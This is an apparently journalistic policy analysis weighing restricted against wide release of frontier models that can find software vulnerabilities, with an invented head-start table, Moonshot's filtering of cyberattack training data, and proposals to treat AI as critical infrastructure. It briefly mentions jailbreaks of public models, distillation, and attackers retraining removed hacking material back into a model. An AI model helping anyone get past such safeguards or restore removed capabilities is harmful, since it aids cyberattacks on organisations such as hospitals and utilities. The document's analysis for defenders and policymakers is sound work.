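Supporters of restriction can argue that patches are slow to reach machines in use, and that a restriction gives defenders some of the time they need. The government can also reverse a restriction later, which isn't true of a break-in. Restriction doesn't depend on safeguards that even their maker expects to fail eventually. Wide release may also help rivals catch up through distillation, as Moonshot allegedly did with Fable 5.

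Supporters of wide access can answer that restricted programmes rarely include the most exposed organisations. A programme with 150 members can fix widely used software, but it won't find the forgotten remote connection at a county hospital. If hostile groups will have similar models within months, such hospitals need to start looking for these weaknesses now. Safeguards may also be working, since the misuse that Anthropic reported in September involved only its weaker models.

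But access alone would not solve the hospital's problem. According to Verizon's figures, organisations leave most of the flaws on CISA's published list at least partly unfixed, and they don't need AI to find those. If a model finds another 200 flaws for three overworked technicians to fix, it may just add to their backlog. The companies that signed the August letter seem to understand this, since they also asked for staff and money.

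### How long a head start lasts

Restricting a model works only until attackers can get a similar one elsewhere, most obviously an open-weight model. CyberScoop estimates that open-weight models lag by six to eight months. If that is right, one as good as Mythos Preview would be free to download between October and December 2026, so the head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders in April would be ending about now. The estimate may not hold for hacking, because a model that is close behind in general ability can be further behind in a particular skill.

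An invented example shows how much such a head start could help. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws that nobody could find before. Once everyone has the model, defenders fix 25 per cent of the remaining flaws each month. The last column counts each flaw once for every month it stays open after attackers get the model.

| Who has the model first | Flaws left when attackers get it | Total exposure, in flaw-months |
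|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Trusted partners for six months, fixing 15% a month | 377 | About 1,510 |
| Trusted partners for three months, fixing 15% a month | 614 | About 2,460 |
| Trusted partners for six months, fixing 2% a month | 886 | About 3,540 |
| Nobody for six months | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The head start helps only if the partners use it to fix vulnerabilities. Withholding the model from defenders too, as the June directive in effect did, only delays their exposure unless they use the time to harden their systems in other ways. The first row overstates the danger of a release like Fable 5's, because its safeguards keep most attackers from using the model's full ability.

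The timing is different for a pause on encryption research, because moving to new encryption methods takes years and even a long delay would be useful. But Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third group could find them too. A pause by American companies would give the country time only until another group found them.

American officials can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so developers have to build in any restriction during training. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October after removing cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, and that its predecessor had scored 33 per cent. The removal therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

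The effect could be larger in a long attack. If the score were the chance of completing one task, and an attack needed ten such tasks in a row, the chance of finishing would fall from 37 per cent to 12. But an attacker who can retry failed tasks would make up much of that loss, and a skilled one could train the missing material back into the model. Moonshot's method is cheap and worth copying, but it probably hinders capable attackers less than it hinders novices.

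All this favours a short head start for a large group of defenders over either extreme.

### Protecting the models themselves

A restriction also fails if somebody steals the model. In August, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, which would put CISA in charge of protecting it from cyberattack, CyberScoop reported. The sector would include frontier models, their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), chips and data centres. Data centres have already become military targets, and Iranian drones have hit some of Amazon's.

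Designating AI a critical sector would mostly help its companies, which could get incident response, security software and tailored threat intelligence, often for free. Designation would not settle who may use a model, but the government could more easily justify restricting a model to trusted partners if it also helped protect the model's weights from foreign spies.

Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, perhaps within the existing information technology sector. He also predicts a fight over who would lead, and notes that the space and cloud computing industries have argued for similar treatment. CISA may not be able to take on much more. It already manages eight sectors, and the administration cut its staff by about a third last year, as Crellin notes. AI companies are also among the richest in the world, and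 free federal help would arguably do more good at a rural water utility.

### Evidence for restriction or for wide access

The case for restriction would be much stronger if attackers with the best withheld model regularly succeeded where similar attackers with the best freely available model failed. Testers would have to repeat that comparison every few months, because the freely available models keep improving. Proof of a universal jailbreak for a public model would also favour restriction, since the public version would then be as dangerous as the withheld one.

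It would also help if Anthropic and the federal clearinghouse published how many serious flaws Project Glasswing's partners found each month, and how many of the affected systems had been patched 30 and 90 days later. High figures for both would justify giving defenders a head start with the next model. If partners found thousands of flaws but few systems were patched, a longer restriction would achieve little.

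To test wide access, CISA could choose 300 small utilities at random from those that applied for help. For six months, 100 would get a strong model, 100 would get the model and a visiting specialist, and 100 would wait their turn. Inspectors would then count the serious weaknesses left unfixed at each utility. If the averages were 7 with the model, 6 with the model and specialist, and 20 for those still waiting, that would be a good argument for distributing models quickly. If they were 18, 6 and 20, the utilities would mainly need people, and the choice of model would hardly matter.

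The June shutdown was an unplanned experiment that offers some evidence. Glasswing partners could compare how many flaws they found and fixed in the 18 days before it, during it and after access returned. If the numbers barely changed because their staff had switched to GPT-5.5 or an older Claude, the experts were right that the Mythos models were not unique, but they overestimated the harm the directive would do.
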